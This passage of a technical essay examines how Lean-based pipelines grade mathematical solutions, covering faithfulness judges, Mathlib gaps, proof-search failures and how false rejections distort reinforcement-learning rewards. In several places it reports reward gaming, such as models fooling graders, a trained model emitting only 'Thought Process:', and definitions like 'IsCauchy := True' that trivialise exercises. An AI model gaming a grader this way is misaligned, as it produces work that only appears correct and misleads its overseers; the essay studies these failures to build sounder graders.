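A judge's strictness depends partly on its instructions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six specific types of fault, one at a time, in 92 benchmark problems. It found 91% of the real faults, but only 24% of its reports were right. The published figures imply that it reported a fault in about half the cases where there was none.

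A better judge can reduce both errors at once. On the 59 Aristotle translations, an automated scorer called LeanScorer refused 11 of the 47 faithful ones and passed 3 of the 12 unfaithful ones, while the two-judge rule refused 3 faithful ones and passed 2 unfaithful ones. For a given judge, though, moving the pass mark reduces one error but increases the other. When Zhang and colleagues lowered it from 9 to 7, refusals of their agent's translations fell from 67 to 56, and raising it to 10 increased refusals to 86. They don't report how many of the affected translations were faithful.

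Whether leniency helps the whole pipeline depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose that 80% of an autoformalizer's translations are faithful, 15% are unprovable and 5% are trivially true, and that the prover succeeds whenever the translation of a correct solution is provable. Using the error rates for Beyond Compilation from the table above, the pipeline's errors would be:

| Judge | One attempt: correct solutions rejected | One attempt: wrong solutions accepted | Retries: correct solutions rejected | Retries: wrong solutions accepted |
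|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 alone | 21% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 29% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Combined checks | 51% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

If the pipeline requests only one translation, the most lenient judge rejects the fewest correct solutions. If it keeps requesting translations until the judge passes one, the order reverses and the strictest judge is best on both counts. A refusal then only leads to another attempt, but if the judge passes an unprovable statement, the search for a better one ends. This probably happened when Magenta ran without its judge.

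The retry columns assume that attempts are independent, which is too optimistic. A judge that wrongly treats a standard Mathlib definition as unfaithful may refuse every faithful translation that uses it. If the strictest judge did this for one problem in ten, retries could not bring its false-rejection rate much below 10%, and the most lenient judge might again be the better choice. A team can measure how often this happens by running the judge on several expert-approved translations of each problem and counting the problems for which it refuses them all.

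## Missing library support, code that does not compile, and proof search that runs out

A pipeline with a perfect translator and judge would still reject some correct solutions, because Mathlib may lack a concept they use, the code may not compile, or the prover may run out of attempts. By late 2026, automated systems could recover many of these solutions by using more compute on each one. Misspelled names and syntax errors are easy to fix, but a missing definition takes far more work because whoever adds it also has to prove the basic facts about it.

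### Three kinds of library gap

If Mathlib had no definition of the least common multiple, the autoformalizer would have to write one to state the theorem in the LCM problem. If Mathlib had the definition but not the theorem that the GCD times the LCM equals the product of the two numbers, the statement would compile, but the prover would have to prove that theorem first, and a three-line proof might grow to fifty lines. If the prover wrote `Nat.gcd_times_lcm` instead of `Nat.gcd_mul_lcm`, Lean would reject the proof even though Mathlib contains everything it needs.

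A wrong name is the easiest of these to fix, because a search tool can find the right one. Models often invent plausible names, such as `Padic.valuation_nonneg`, an example from *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*. Mathlib's maintainers also rename theorems, and a model trained on an older version may keep using the old name.

*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often Mathlib lacks essential material. Its authors collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 fields and set aside 23 (7%) because formalizing them would have required too much new library code. In one, from a textbook on Riemannian geometry (the study of curved spaces), the task is to prove that if a ball has the largest volume its curvature allows, the space inside it has constant curvature. Mathlib lacks many of the definitions needed to state this, as well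 as the Bishop–Gromov inequality, which the standard proof uses.

If correct solutions were spread evenly over the 321 problems, a pipeline that never extends the library would reject at least 7% of those solutions, however good its prover. The share is probably lower for school competitions, which use concepts that Mathlib covers well, and higher for research mathematics.

### The cost of a new definition

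A pipeline can write a missing definition, but the new definition lacks the many proved facts that come with Mathlib's own. To measure how much this matters, Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TAOBENCH*, took 150 exercises from the Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which builds much of its mathematics from scratch, and rewrote each one using Mathlib's definitions. Human experts found problems in 33 of the rewritten versions and corrected them. The provers then tried both versions, with Tao's definitions included wherever an exercise needed them.

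| Model | Attempts per exercise | Proved with Tao's definitions | Proved with Mathlib's definitions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49% | 73% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41% | 69% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46% | 61% |

The specialized provers in the first four rows scored on average about 28 percentage points lower on Tao's versions than on the Mathlib versions. The gap depended on how many new definitions an exercise needed. They proved 67% of Tao's versions and 68% of the Mathlib versions when an exercise needed none, but 6% and 53% when it needed ten or more.

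One exercise is to prove backwards induction, which states that if a property holds for n, and holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1, then it holds for every number up to n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none. Tao builds the natural numbers from scratch and defines m ≤ n to mean that n = m + a for some a, so the prover first has to prove facts about order and addition that Mathlib supplies.

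Taylor and colleagues conclude that provers trained on Mathlib generalize poorly to unfamiliar definitions. The induction example suggests that some of the gap also comes from extra work that any prover would have to do. But Mathlib's version is not always easier. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved Tao's version of a theorem about limits in 2 of 128 attempts but never proved the Mathlib version, which uses a more abstract definition of a limit.

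New definitions also need their own faithfulness check. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model trying only to make code compile may write `abbrev Sequence.IsCauchy := True`, which makes every sequence a Cauchy sequence and can make the exercise trivial.

### Compile errors and timeouts

Even when the library has everything a proof needs, most attempts to write it in Lean can fail. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* classifies 56,443 failed proofs written by 14 models. The models worked from formal statements of 50 competition problems in miniF2F and 50 theorems in miniCTX, a collection whose theorems depend on definitions and lemmas supplied with them. Each model made 32 independent attempts at every theorem, and in a separate run it had up to 32 rounds to correct its proof using Lean's error messages.

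| What went wrong | All failures | miniCTX | miniF2F |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A tactic failed | 14.4% | 16.5% | 11.5% |
| Syntax error | 14.2% | 18.7% | 8.0% |
| Something remained to be proved | 13.3% | 9.8% | 18.1% |
| No usable proof, e.g. `sorry` or an empty reply | 12.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Type mismatch | 10.1% | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| Unknown name | 7.7% | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Other elaboration error | 6.7% | 9.6% | 2.8% |
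| Proof continued after it was complete | 6.6% | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| An arithmetic tactic failed | 4.6% | 0.6% | 10.1% |
| Timeout | 4.5% | 6.2% | 2.2% |
| Other | 5.0% | 5.6% | 4.2% |

Timeouts make up only 4.5% of the failures, but this understates the effect of search limits because it counts only cases where Lean exceeded its own limit on the work of checking a proof. When some models ran out of tokens while writing, the service returned an empty reply, which counts as "no usable proof". The search has also run out when all 32 attempts at a theorem fail, whatever error ended each attempt.

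A low share of timeouts may also mean that most attempts failed before they could time out. Suppose 100 proofs fail, 60 because of bad syntax or wrong names, 30 because of a wrong step and 10 because of a timeout. If a developer repairs the first 60 and they then fail in the same proportions as the other 40, another 15 will time out. Timeouts rise from 10 to 25 even though the prover's search is no worse.

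Some of the differences between models fit this explanation. Timeouts occurred in 9.3% of the failures of Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two strongest models in the study. They occurred in only 0.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's failures, while 43% were type mismatches or unknown names. DeepSeek 3.2 is an exception, because it had the highest share of timeouts (10.6%) but was not among the strongest models.

Leanstral, the prover in Magenta, provides better evidence because it tests and repairs its code before submitting it. Leang and colleagues recorded the errors Leanstral encountered while working and the errors that remained in its failed submissions. Unknown names fell from 15% of errors to none, type mismatches from 7% to none, and syntax errors from 8% to under 1%. Timeouts and other resource limits rose from 6% to 9%. Most of the errors in failed submissions were unfinished goals or failed tactics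 (64%) and forbidden shortcuts (27%).

Feedback helps less when the proof is incomplete. Yuan and colleagues gave models up to three turns with Lean's error messages, without increasing the total number of attempts. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 9.1% to 13.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 5.0% to 7.5%. The messages mostly helped with syntax and elaboration errors. The proofs then often failed because of unfinished goals, type mismatches or theorems that did not apply.

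A pipeline also has to run the code, because models are bad at predicting whether it will compile. Yuan and colleagues showed four models some strange-looking Lean theorems, all of which compile. GPT-5.5 predicted that they would compile in 58% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 4%, even though both were good at explaining what the theorems meant. A pipeline that let such a model discard code without running it would lose many usable translations.

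### How Magenta recovers from failures

Magenta, which Leang and colleagues released in September 2026, combines most of these repairs. It has an autoformalizer, a faithfulness judge, a prover and a reasoner that writes the solutions. Its error judge, described earlier, sends failed proofs back to the prover (SYNTAX) or the reasoner (MATH).

Leang and colleagues instruct the error judge to choose MATH only if the solution is false or insufficient and Lean's response shows the flaw. Timeouts, missing lemmas, difficult proofs and ambiguous cases all count as SYNTAX. This rule helps avoid rejecting correct solutions, but it can keep the prover trying to prove a false theorem.

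One AIME problem asks how many permutations of six objects return every object to its original place after six applications. The reasoner misread six applications as seven and answered 1. The Lean statement kept the six applications but gave the count as 1, which is false. The faithfulness judge approved it because it checks the translation, not the answer. The prover followed the faulty solution and wrote a proof about seven applications, so its theorem did not match the approved statement. The error judge classified the failure as MATH, and the reasoner started again and found the right answer, 396, which the prover proved.

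With its full budget, Magenta reached a verified correct answer with each of four reasoners on all 93 problems from AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The smallest reasoner, K2-Horizon-7B, answered only 69 of them correctly on its own.

For each problem, Magenta could try up to 32 solutions, 512 Lean statements per answer and 4,096 proofs per statement. How many statements it needed depended on the autoformalizer. GPT-5.6 Sol produced an accepted statement on the first call for about 66% of the AIME 2026 problems and covered all 30 within six calls. The openly available Goedel-Formalizer managed 42% on the first call and needed about 120 calls to cover all 30.

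Goedel-Formalizer needed the extra calls because the pipeline could use only about 22% of its statements. About 33% did not compile, mostly because of mismatched types or missing information about mathematical structures. Another 45% compiled but failed the judge's faithfulness check, although the judge may have rejected some of them by mistake.

In the run without a faithfulness judge, five of Magenta's eleven proofs certified wrong answers. That run used a lower-budget mode that processed problems in batches. Three of the five wrong answers came from statements that were weakened or already contained the answer, one from a statement that left out an essential part of the problem, and one from mistranslated geometry. Even with the judge, the lower-budget mode left 11 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems unverified, though Magenta eventually solved all 11 with the full budget.

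### Why a perfect score is not a zero false-negative rate

Magenta can replace its solutions, so it can solve every problem and still be an imperfect grader. Suppose it receives 100 correct solutions, proves 70 as written, and replaces the other 30 with ones that are easier to formalize. It has solved every problem, but its false-negative rate as a grader of the original solutions is 30%.

The error judge's labels on AIME 2026 suggest that some of its rejections would have been questionable in a grader. It sent K2-Horizon-7B's work back 14 times. Leang and colleagues attribute four of these cases to misreading the problem, four to unsupported steps, three to calculation errors and one to an invalid construction. The other two came after repeated attempts to repair the Lean proof failed. Those two could have been false rejections, since a failed Lean proof does not show that the mathematics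 is wrong. The four solutions with unsupported steps may also have had the right answer, and a final-answer pipeline should have accepted any that did.

The perfect score is more informative about final-answer grading. All correct solutions to an AIME or HMMT problem have the same answer, and Magenta eventually proved a statement of that answer for every problem. A final-answer pipeline that had the same resources and could find its own argument might therefore reject very few correct solutions. Magenta had no failures on 93 problems, so the 95% Wilson interval for the share it cannot prove is 0% to 4%. This applies only to similar problems and to a pipeline with as many resources.

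The result for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) depends more heavily on rewriting. Magenta proved all six problems, but K2-Horizon-7B needed an average of 5.7 mathematical revisions per problem. When Leang and colleagues replaced this process with 8 to 16 independent attempts per problem, they verified only one of the six. They had a former IMO medallist and an AI grader mark the finished solutions, but finding false rejections would require marks for the earlier versions that the pipeline sent back.

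### Why retries help less than expected

If each attempt fails independently with probability b, all k attempts fail with probability bᵏ. Four attempts would then cut a 30% failure rate to 0.8%.

This calculation also assumes that all solutions are equally difficult. Suppose half of them fail 10% of the time and the other half fail 50% of the time. The average is still 30%, but after four attempts the failure rate is

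(0.1⁴ + 0.5⁴) / 2 ≈ 3.1%,

nearly four times as high. In general, the average of bᵏ across solutions is at least as large as the average b raised to the power k. Differences in difficulty therefore make retries less effective than the simple formula predicts.

If each call to Goedel-Formalizer had an independent 42% chance of success, six calls would cover 1 − 0.58⁶ ≈ 96% of the problems. Six calls actually covered 68%, because some problems were easy to translate and others needed dozens of calls.

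Repeated attempts can also be almost identical. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, two versions of Goedel-Prover did no better with 32 independent attempts than with one. The researchers suspect that the temperature setting, which makes a model's outputs vary, had not taken effect.

A missing definition is the extreme case. If the pipeline can't write the definition, every attempt fails, so b = 1 and bᵏ = 1 for any number of retries. Let u be the share of correct solutions that need a missing definition, and let c be the chance that an attempt at any other solution fails. The failure rate after k attempts is

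u + (1 − u)cᵏ.

With u = 7%, as in MathAdv, and c = 25%, one attempt fails about 30% of the time. Four attempts bring the rate down to 7.4%, and more attempts cannot bring it below 7%. If the system learns to write usable definitions for 80% of the affected solutions, the minimum falls to 1.4%. The system can also save each definition, and any facts proved about it, for later solutions.

Revising proofs with Lean's error messages does not always help. On miniF2F, it raised the average success rate by 7.7 percentage points compared with 32 independent attempts, but on miniCTX it lowered the average by 1.4 points. On miniCTX, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 22 points, while Gemini 3 Flash lost 24. Each model had only one series of revisions per theorem, so chance could explain part of these differences. The researchers also suspect that some models lose track of earlier errors when the statements and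 error messages are long.

### Formalizing research papers in about two days

Armstrong's projects show that AI agents can now write large amounts of missing library material. Armstrong and several collaborators completed these four, along with three others, within about three weeks in the autumn of 2026:

| Project | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on fluid flow | About 48 hours | 414,000 |
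| Escauriaza–Seregin–Šverák and related theorems on fluid flow | About 48 hours | 208,000 |
| A 145-page paper by Armstrong and Vicol | About 36 hours | 270,000 |
| A paper by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol | 1 to 2 days | 87,000 |

In Armstrong's setup, one model coordinates up to 12 others, and the cheap model that writes much of the code gets about 80% of it right. The agents that Yuan and colleagues tested on MathAdv built far less. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran on GPT-5.4 and had one attempt of up to ten minutes per problem. It proved about 14% of the theorems, and only seven of its proofs built a chain of three or more intermediate results. Newer models and much longer runs probably both contributed to Armstrong's success.

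Armstrong recommends a $200 subscription to each of two AI services. If these are monthly prices and the agents run continuously, the subscriptions cost about 56 cents an hour, so grading one solution with a project of 36 to 48 hours would cost roughly $20 to $27. Armstrong uses several subscriptions and a server with many processors, so the real cost is higher.

Most solutions are much shorter than a research paper. The 145-page paper took about 15 minutes a page, so a two-page solution would take half an hour at that pace. Grading eight solutions to each of 10,000 problems would then take 40,000 hours, or more than four and a half years on one such setup. Short solutions may also take longer per page, because a two-page proof about a concept that Mathlib lacks could require much of the same groundwork as a long paper.

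### Is the false-negative rate falling?

Nobody appears to have measured the trend directly by running an older and a newer pipeline on the same expert-graded solutions. Indirect evidence suggests that these failures have fallen rapidly for pipelines with large budgets. The 2025 models in *FATE* almost never turned their correct algebra proofs into valid Lean in one pass. In spring 2026, the best models in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* proved 92% of miniF2F theorems and 86% of miniCTX theorems within 32 rounds of feedback. By October, Armstrong was formalizing whole research papers.

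Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor report similar progress in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. In February and March 2026, they had to design or borrow special workflows to formalize their papers, but by November these were largely unnecessary. They now offer a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from results already in Mathlib.

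That condition excludes many of the papers for which missing library support would be a problem. Armstrong and Liehr and colleagues also choose what to formalize, and a list of completed projects does not show how many attempts failed. A proof-level grader can't choose which solutions it grades and usually has a fixed budget, so its false-negative rate could remain high even as the rate approaches zero for a pipeline that can spend days on each solution.

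## What false rejections do to a training reward

In reinforcement learning with a 0 or 1 reward, a language model writes several solutions to each problem, a grader scores each one, and training makes solutions like those that scored 1 more likely. The score doesn't include the reason for a rejection, so if a Lean pipeline rejects a correct solution because its proof search reached its limit, training makes that solution less likely, just as if it had been wrong.

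### A smaller gap between right and wrong

Suppose the grader has a false-positive rate of a and a false-negative rate of b. Correct solutions then earn 1 − b on average and incorrect ones earn a, so the gap between them is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

A perfect grader has a gap of 1. With LeanSide's false-negative rate of 27% and an assumed false-positive rate of 2%, the gap is 0.71. If errors affect all correct solutions equally, they weaken the signal but don't reverse it while a + b is below 1. Even a pipeline that rejects 90% of correct solutions gives some useful signal if it accepts fewer than 10% of incorrect ones. When a + b equals 1, the reward carries no information, and when it exceeds 1, training favors wrong solutions.

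Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how the gap affects training under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm. GRPO compares each solution with the others that the model wrote for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the simplest version of the analysis, the share p of wrong solutions falls at a speed proportional to

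(1 − a − b) × p²(1 − p)² / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as the gap is positive, errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

The formula also implies that false rejections slow learning most near the end of training. When the grader makes no errors and the model is almost always right, σ is tiny, so dividing by it magnifies the effect of the rare wrong solution. False rejections keep σ large, which weakens this effect. If b is 27% and a is 0, learning runs at about 76% of its error-free speed when half the solutions are wrong, but at only 16% when 1% are wrong.

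### False contrasts within a group

Suppose all eight solutions in a group are correct. A perfect grader gives each a 1, so every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on the model. If the false rejection rate b is 27% and rejections are independent, all eight solutions pass only 0.73⁸ ≈ 8% of the time, and they almost never all fail. About 92% of these groups therefore contain both accepted and rejected solutions, and training favors the accepted ones even though all are correct. If b were 5%, this would still happen in about 34% of such groups.

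When the grader rejects one of the eight correct solutions in a group, that solution gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. The advantages would be the same if that solution were wrong. If rejections are random, these updates cancel out over many groups, and the main effect is wasted training.

It is a strong assumption that false rejections of different solutions are independent. A final-answer pipeline that checks each distinct answer once gives all the correct solutions in a group the same verdict, so it never rewards one correct solution over another. But when it fails to prove the right answer, correct and incorrect solutions all get 0, and the model can't learn from that group to prefer the correct ones.

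Many graders probably fall between these extremes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) studied 24,998 groups of eight solutions by a small Qwen model, graded by programs that compare final answers. The correlation between grading errors in the same group was 0.53, so eight solutions carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to 0 for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Some of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between problems. If a Lean pipeline's false rejections clustered this strongly, about 46% of all-correct groups would receive both rewards under a standard model of correlated outcomes (the beta-binomial), compared with 92% if the rejections were independent.

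### When some correct methods fail more often

False rejections do more harm when the pipeline rejects some correct methods more often than others, because the error doesn't average out. Suppose a model knows two correct methods for a type of problem and uses each half the time. The pipeline rejects 5% of solutions by the first method and 50% by the second, which is harder to formalize. The overall false-negative rate is 27.5%, almost the same as LeanSide's, but solutions by the first method receive an average reward of 0.95 and those by the second 0.50. In a group that contains both, the first method tends to score above the group average and the second below it, so training steadily shifts the model towards the first.

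According to Rad and colleagues, GRPO tends to concentrate on a single correct method, usually the one the model favored at the start, even with a perfect grader. If the grader falsely rejects some methods more often than others, it can change which method the model ends up using. In the LCM problem, a model that explained the product rule with overlapping circles would learn to write the formula instead. That does little harm here, but the method that formalizes easily may not work on some problems.

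The overall false-negative rate can also be falsely reassuring. It falls from 27.5% towards 5% as the model abandons the second method, even though the pipeline hasn't improved. A team should therefore track how often the model uses each method as well as how often the pipeline rejects it.

GRPO compares each solution only with others to the same problem, so a high false-negative rate in combinatorics makes the model learn combinatorics more slowly but doesn't make it prefer algebra. Learning on hard problems can slow in the same way if the grader rejects more of their correct solutions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues studied a language-model grader rather than Lean and found that it rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

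False rejections can also depend on writing style, and training on these can have a useful effect. If a pipeline rejects proofs that don't specify which letters stand for matrices, the model may learn to define its notation. An overall false rejection rate doesn't distinguish this from the model abandoning a valid method, so a team that plans to train on Lean's verdicts should also report the rate by field, method and style.

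### Experiments with other graders

Most evidence on errors in training rewards comes from programs that compare final answers or run tests on code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. One of them, *TinyV* (2025), examines correct answers that rule-based checkers reject, often because the answer contains ordinary words. The table compares three of the studies. The first two trained models on mathematics and the third on Python programming.

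| Study | Grading errors | Score without the errors | Score with them |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lv and colleagues | Reversed rewards on 40% of questions | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| *TinyV* | Natural false rejections by a rule-based checker | 54.5 | 51.8 |
| Rad and colleagues | Mostly false rejections, with a gap of 0.3 | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Rad and colleagues | Mostly false acceptances, with a gap of 0.3 | 20.8 | 14.6 |

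The *TinyV* score "without the errors" comes from a run in which a small language model corrected the false rejections, so some errors probably remained. In the programming study, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections when the gap was the same. Neither run caught up with the error-free one in the time available, so errors that should in theory only delay training can still leave a worse model.

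The pattern of errors also matters. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3 to 4.7 points. This fits the idea that false contrasts within a group are especially harmful. Egashira and colleagues found that random false rejections mostly delayed learning, but that learning stalled when the checker rejected correct answers across a whole domain.

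These results may not carry over to other models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of its rewards, a level that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated easily. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a poor test of reward quality because it gained 21.4 points on a standard benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones.

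### Experiments that use formal checks

The closest test of a Lean reward for informal solutions is *JURY-RL*, in which Chen and colleagues trained three small models on 7,500 competition problems. Lean checked only the most common of eight answers to each problem. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the three models scored 35.4, 31.9 and 43.9 after training with the Lean reward. They scored 35.6, 31.5 and 43.9 after training with the known answers, and 34.0, 30.9 and 41.6 after training with a language model as judge.

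The Lean pipeline rejected 12% of right answers, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. The language-model judge rejected only 3.9% of right answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were right. If half the answers they checked were right, the reward gap, meaning the difference in acceptance rate between right and wrong answers, would be about 0.72 for Lean and 0.66 for the judge. Lean's gap is larger because it accepted fewer wrong answers, which more than made up for its extra false rejections.

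Chen and colleagues also varied the number of proof attempts. With one attempt, Lean verified about 30% of right answers, and with 16 it verified nearly 90%. Cutting the false-negative rate from about 70% to about 10% made little difference to final accuracy. This is encouraging for final-answer pipelines, but it is weak evidence about proof-level ones. The *JURY-RL* check doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, so it can't reward one correct method over another. Chen and colleagues also measured false negatives against known answers, and no expert graded the reasoning.

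A reward for every step can be much harder to earn. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. When the model had to write Lean proofs alongside its reasoning, it earned the full reward on only 13.8% of hard puzzles and 4.4% of a harder set. With their alternative, PRoSFI, the model writes only a formal version of each conclusion and a list of what that conclusion depends on, and an automated prover writes the proofs.

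PRoSFI gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails, and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. On the hard puzzles, 76% of the trained model's solutions had a right answer and sound reasoning, according to a language-model judge, compared with 22% after training on answers alone. The 0.3 also narrows the reward gap between correct methods that are rejected at different rates. If the two correct methods above always reach the right answer, they earn averages of 0.97 and 0.65, instead of the 0.95 and 0.50 they would earn if a failed step reduced the reward to zero. However, the puzzles come with formal versions of their premises, so PRoSFI avoids much of the translation that ordinary mathematics requires.

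Training on proofs written directly in Lean avoids translation. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, gave a prover credit for each step before the first error, and its success rate on miniF2F with 64 attempts rose from 56.7% to 59.2%. A valid proof can still fail by exceeding their 15-second time limit. Because such training doesn't test translation, its good results don't show that Lean can fairly grade solutions in English.

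### What to do with an unproved solution

A team has to choose what reward to give an unproved solution. The table shows the average reward each policy would give the two correct methods from earlier, whose invented false-negative rates are 5% and 50%. The other rates used are also invented: Lean accepts 2% of wrong solutions and refutes another 30%, and a language model reviewing Lean's rejections fails 20% of the correct solutions and passes 10% of the wrong ones.

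| Policy | First correct method | Second correct method | Wrong solution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward zero | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Leave it out (average of those that count) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Ask a language model | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Correct for the average error rate | 1.32 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

Giving rejected solutions zero reward is the simplest policy and has the strongest bias against methods that are hard to formalize. It encourages the model to write whatever the pipeline can handle. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a model trained with a checker that rejected English answers learned to answer in Chinese. A model trained with a Lean pipeline might learn to write clearer steps, but it might also learn phrasings that the autoformalizer mistranslates into something easy to prove.

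Leaving out unproved solutions removes the penalty on the second method, though fewer of that method's solutions count. Training then needs another source of zeros, such as refutations by Lean, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every counted solution earned 1. The model could also exploit this rule by writing vaguely, since a wrong step goes unpenalized if nobody can translate it into Lean but may earn a 0 if it is clear.

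A team could leave out only the solutions that failed for formal reasons, but then it has to identify the causes correctly. *LeanPRM* does this when it builds training data for a natural-language grader. Formal problems, such as a misapplied library theorem, caused 35.8% of the proof failures. A language model reviewed samples of these failures and judged 77% to 93% of the rejected steps sound, so the researchers dropped the whole category. But it also judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two largest categories of supposed mathematical error, and proofs with such errors stayed in the data as negative examples.

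In *JURY-RL*, giving a problem zero reward has the same effect as leaving it out, since the model learns nothing from it either way. Chen and colleagues compared this with three other fallbacks.

| Reward when Lean proves nothing | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero for every solution | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| 1 for a randomly chosen answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| 1 for the most common answer | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
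| Penalty for the most common answer | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

Rewarding the most common answer left two of the models solving none of the AIME problems. The penalty worked best, but it can strongly discourage correct solutions, even when its strength c is small (the experiments used 0.01). GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation, and both are proportional to c, so c cancels out. In the earlier LCM example, each of the six correct solutions gets an advantage of −0.58 and each of the two wrong ones gets +1.73, the same as if the grader had accepted the wrong solutions and rejected the right ones. The penalty probably worked because most unproved answers were wrong. Early in training, the most common answer was right in 51% of groups, so with a false-negative rate of 12%, only about 13% of the unproved answers would have been right.

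Asking a language model to review Lean's rejections rescues many correct solutions, but it also gives wrong ones a second chance. If the model fails a share b′ of the correct solutions it reviews and passes a share a′ of the wrong ones, the reward gap widens only if

b(1 − b′) > (1 − a)a′.

With b at 27%, b′ at 20% and a at 2%, the review helps if the language model passes fewer than 22% of wrong solutions. A better Lean pipeline needs a stricter reviewer. If b falls to 5%, the model has to pass fewer than about 4%.

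Similar reviews have helped final-answer checkers a little. Gupta and Joshi report that *TinyV*, which consults a small model only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found an average gain of 2.3 points with some model-based graders, but models in training learned to fool other graders. In an extreme case from Zhao and colleagues, a language-model judge rewarded responses just for beginning like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". If unproved solutions go to a weaker grader, training can also reward a model for writing proofs that Lean can't check.

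Whole proofs are harder to review than final answers. On IMO-GradingBench, *LeanPRM*'s 4-billion-parameter grader averaged 66.4% accuracy across correct and incorrect proofs, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 85.4%. Doubling this average and subtracting 1 gives the reward gap, which is 0.33 for the small grader and 0.71 for Claude. These figures cover all the proofs, and a reviewer may do worse on those that Lean rejects.

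The last policy corrects for known error rates by replacing each reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b).

On average, a correct solution then earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The team has to apply the correction after GRPO's own scaling, which would otherwise cancel it. The smaller the gap, the more the correction magnifies random variation. In tests by Cai and colleagues, a related method that needs only b raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false rejections depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

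A correction based on the average false-rejection rate leaves the differences in error between methods in place, as the last row of the policy table shows. Using a separate rate for each method would fix this, but only if the team can tell which method a solution uses. No correction can help a method that is always rejected because Mathlib lacks a definition, since it never earns a reward to scale up. The correction also doesn't stop a model from exploiting false acceptances. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect which accepted answers are wrong. They propose auditing some of the model's answers for correctness during training. If experts also audited rejected solutions, they could catch a method that was disappearing because the pipeline kept rejecting it.
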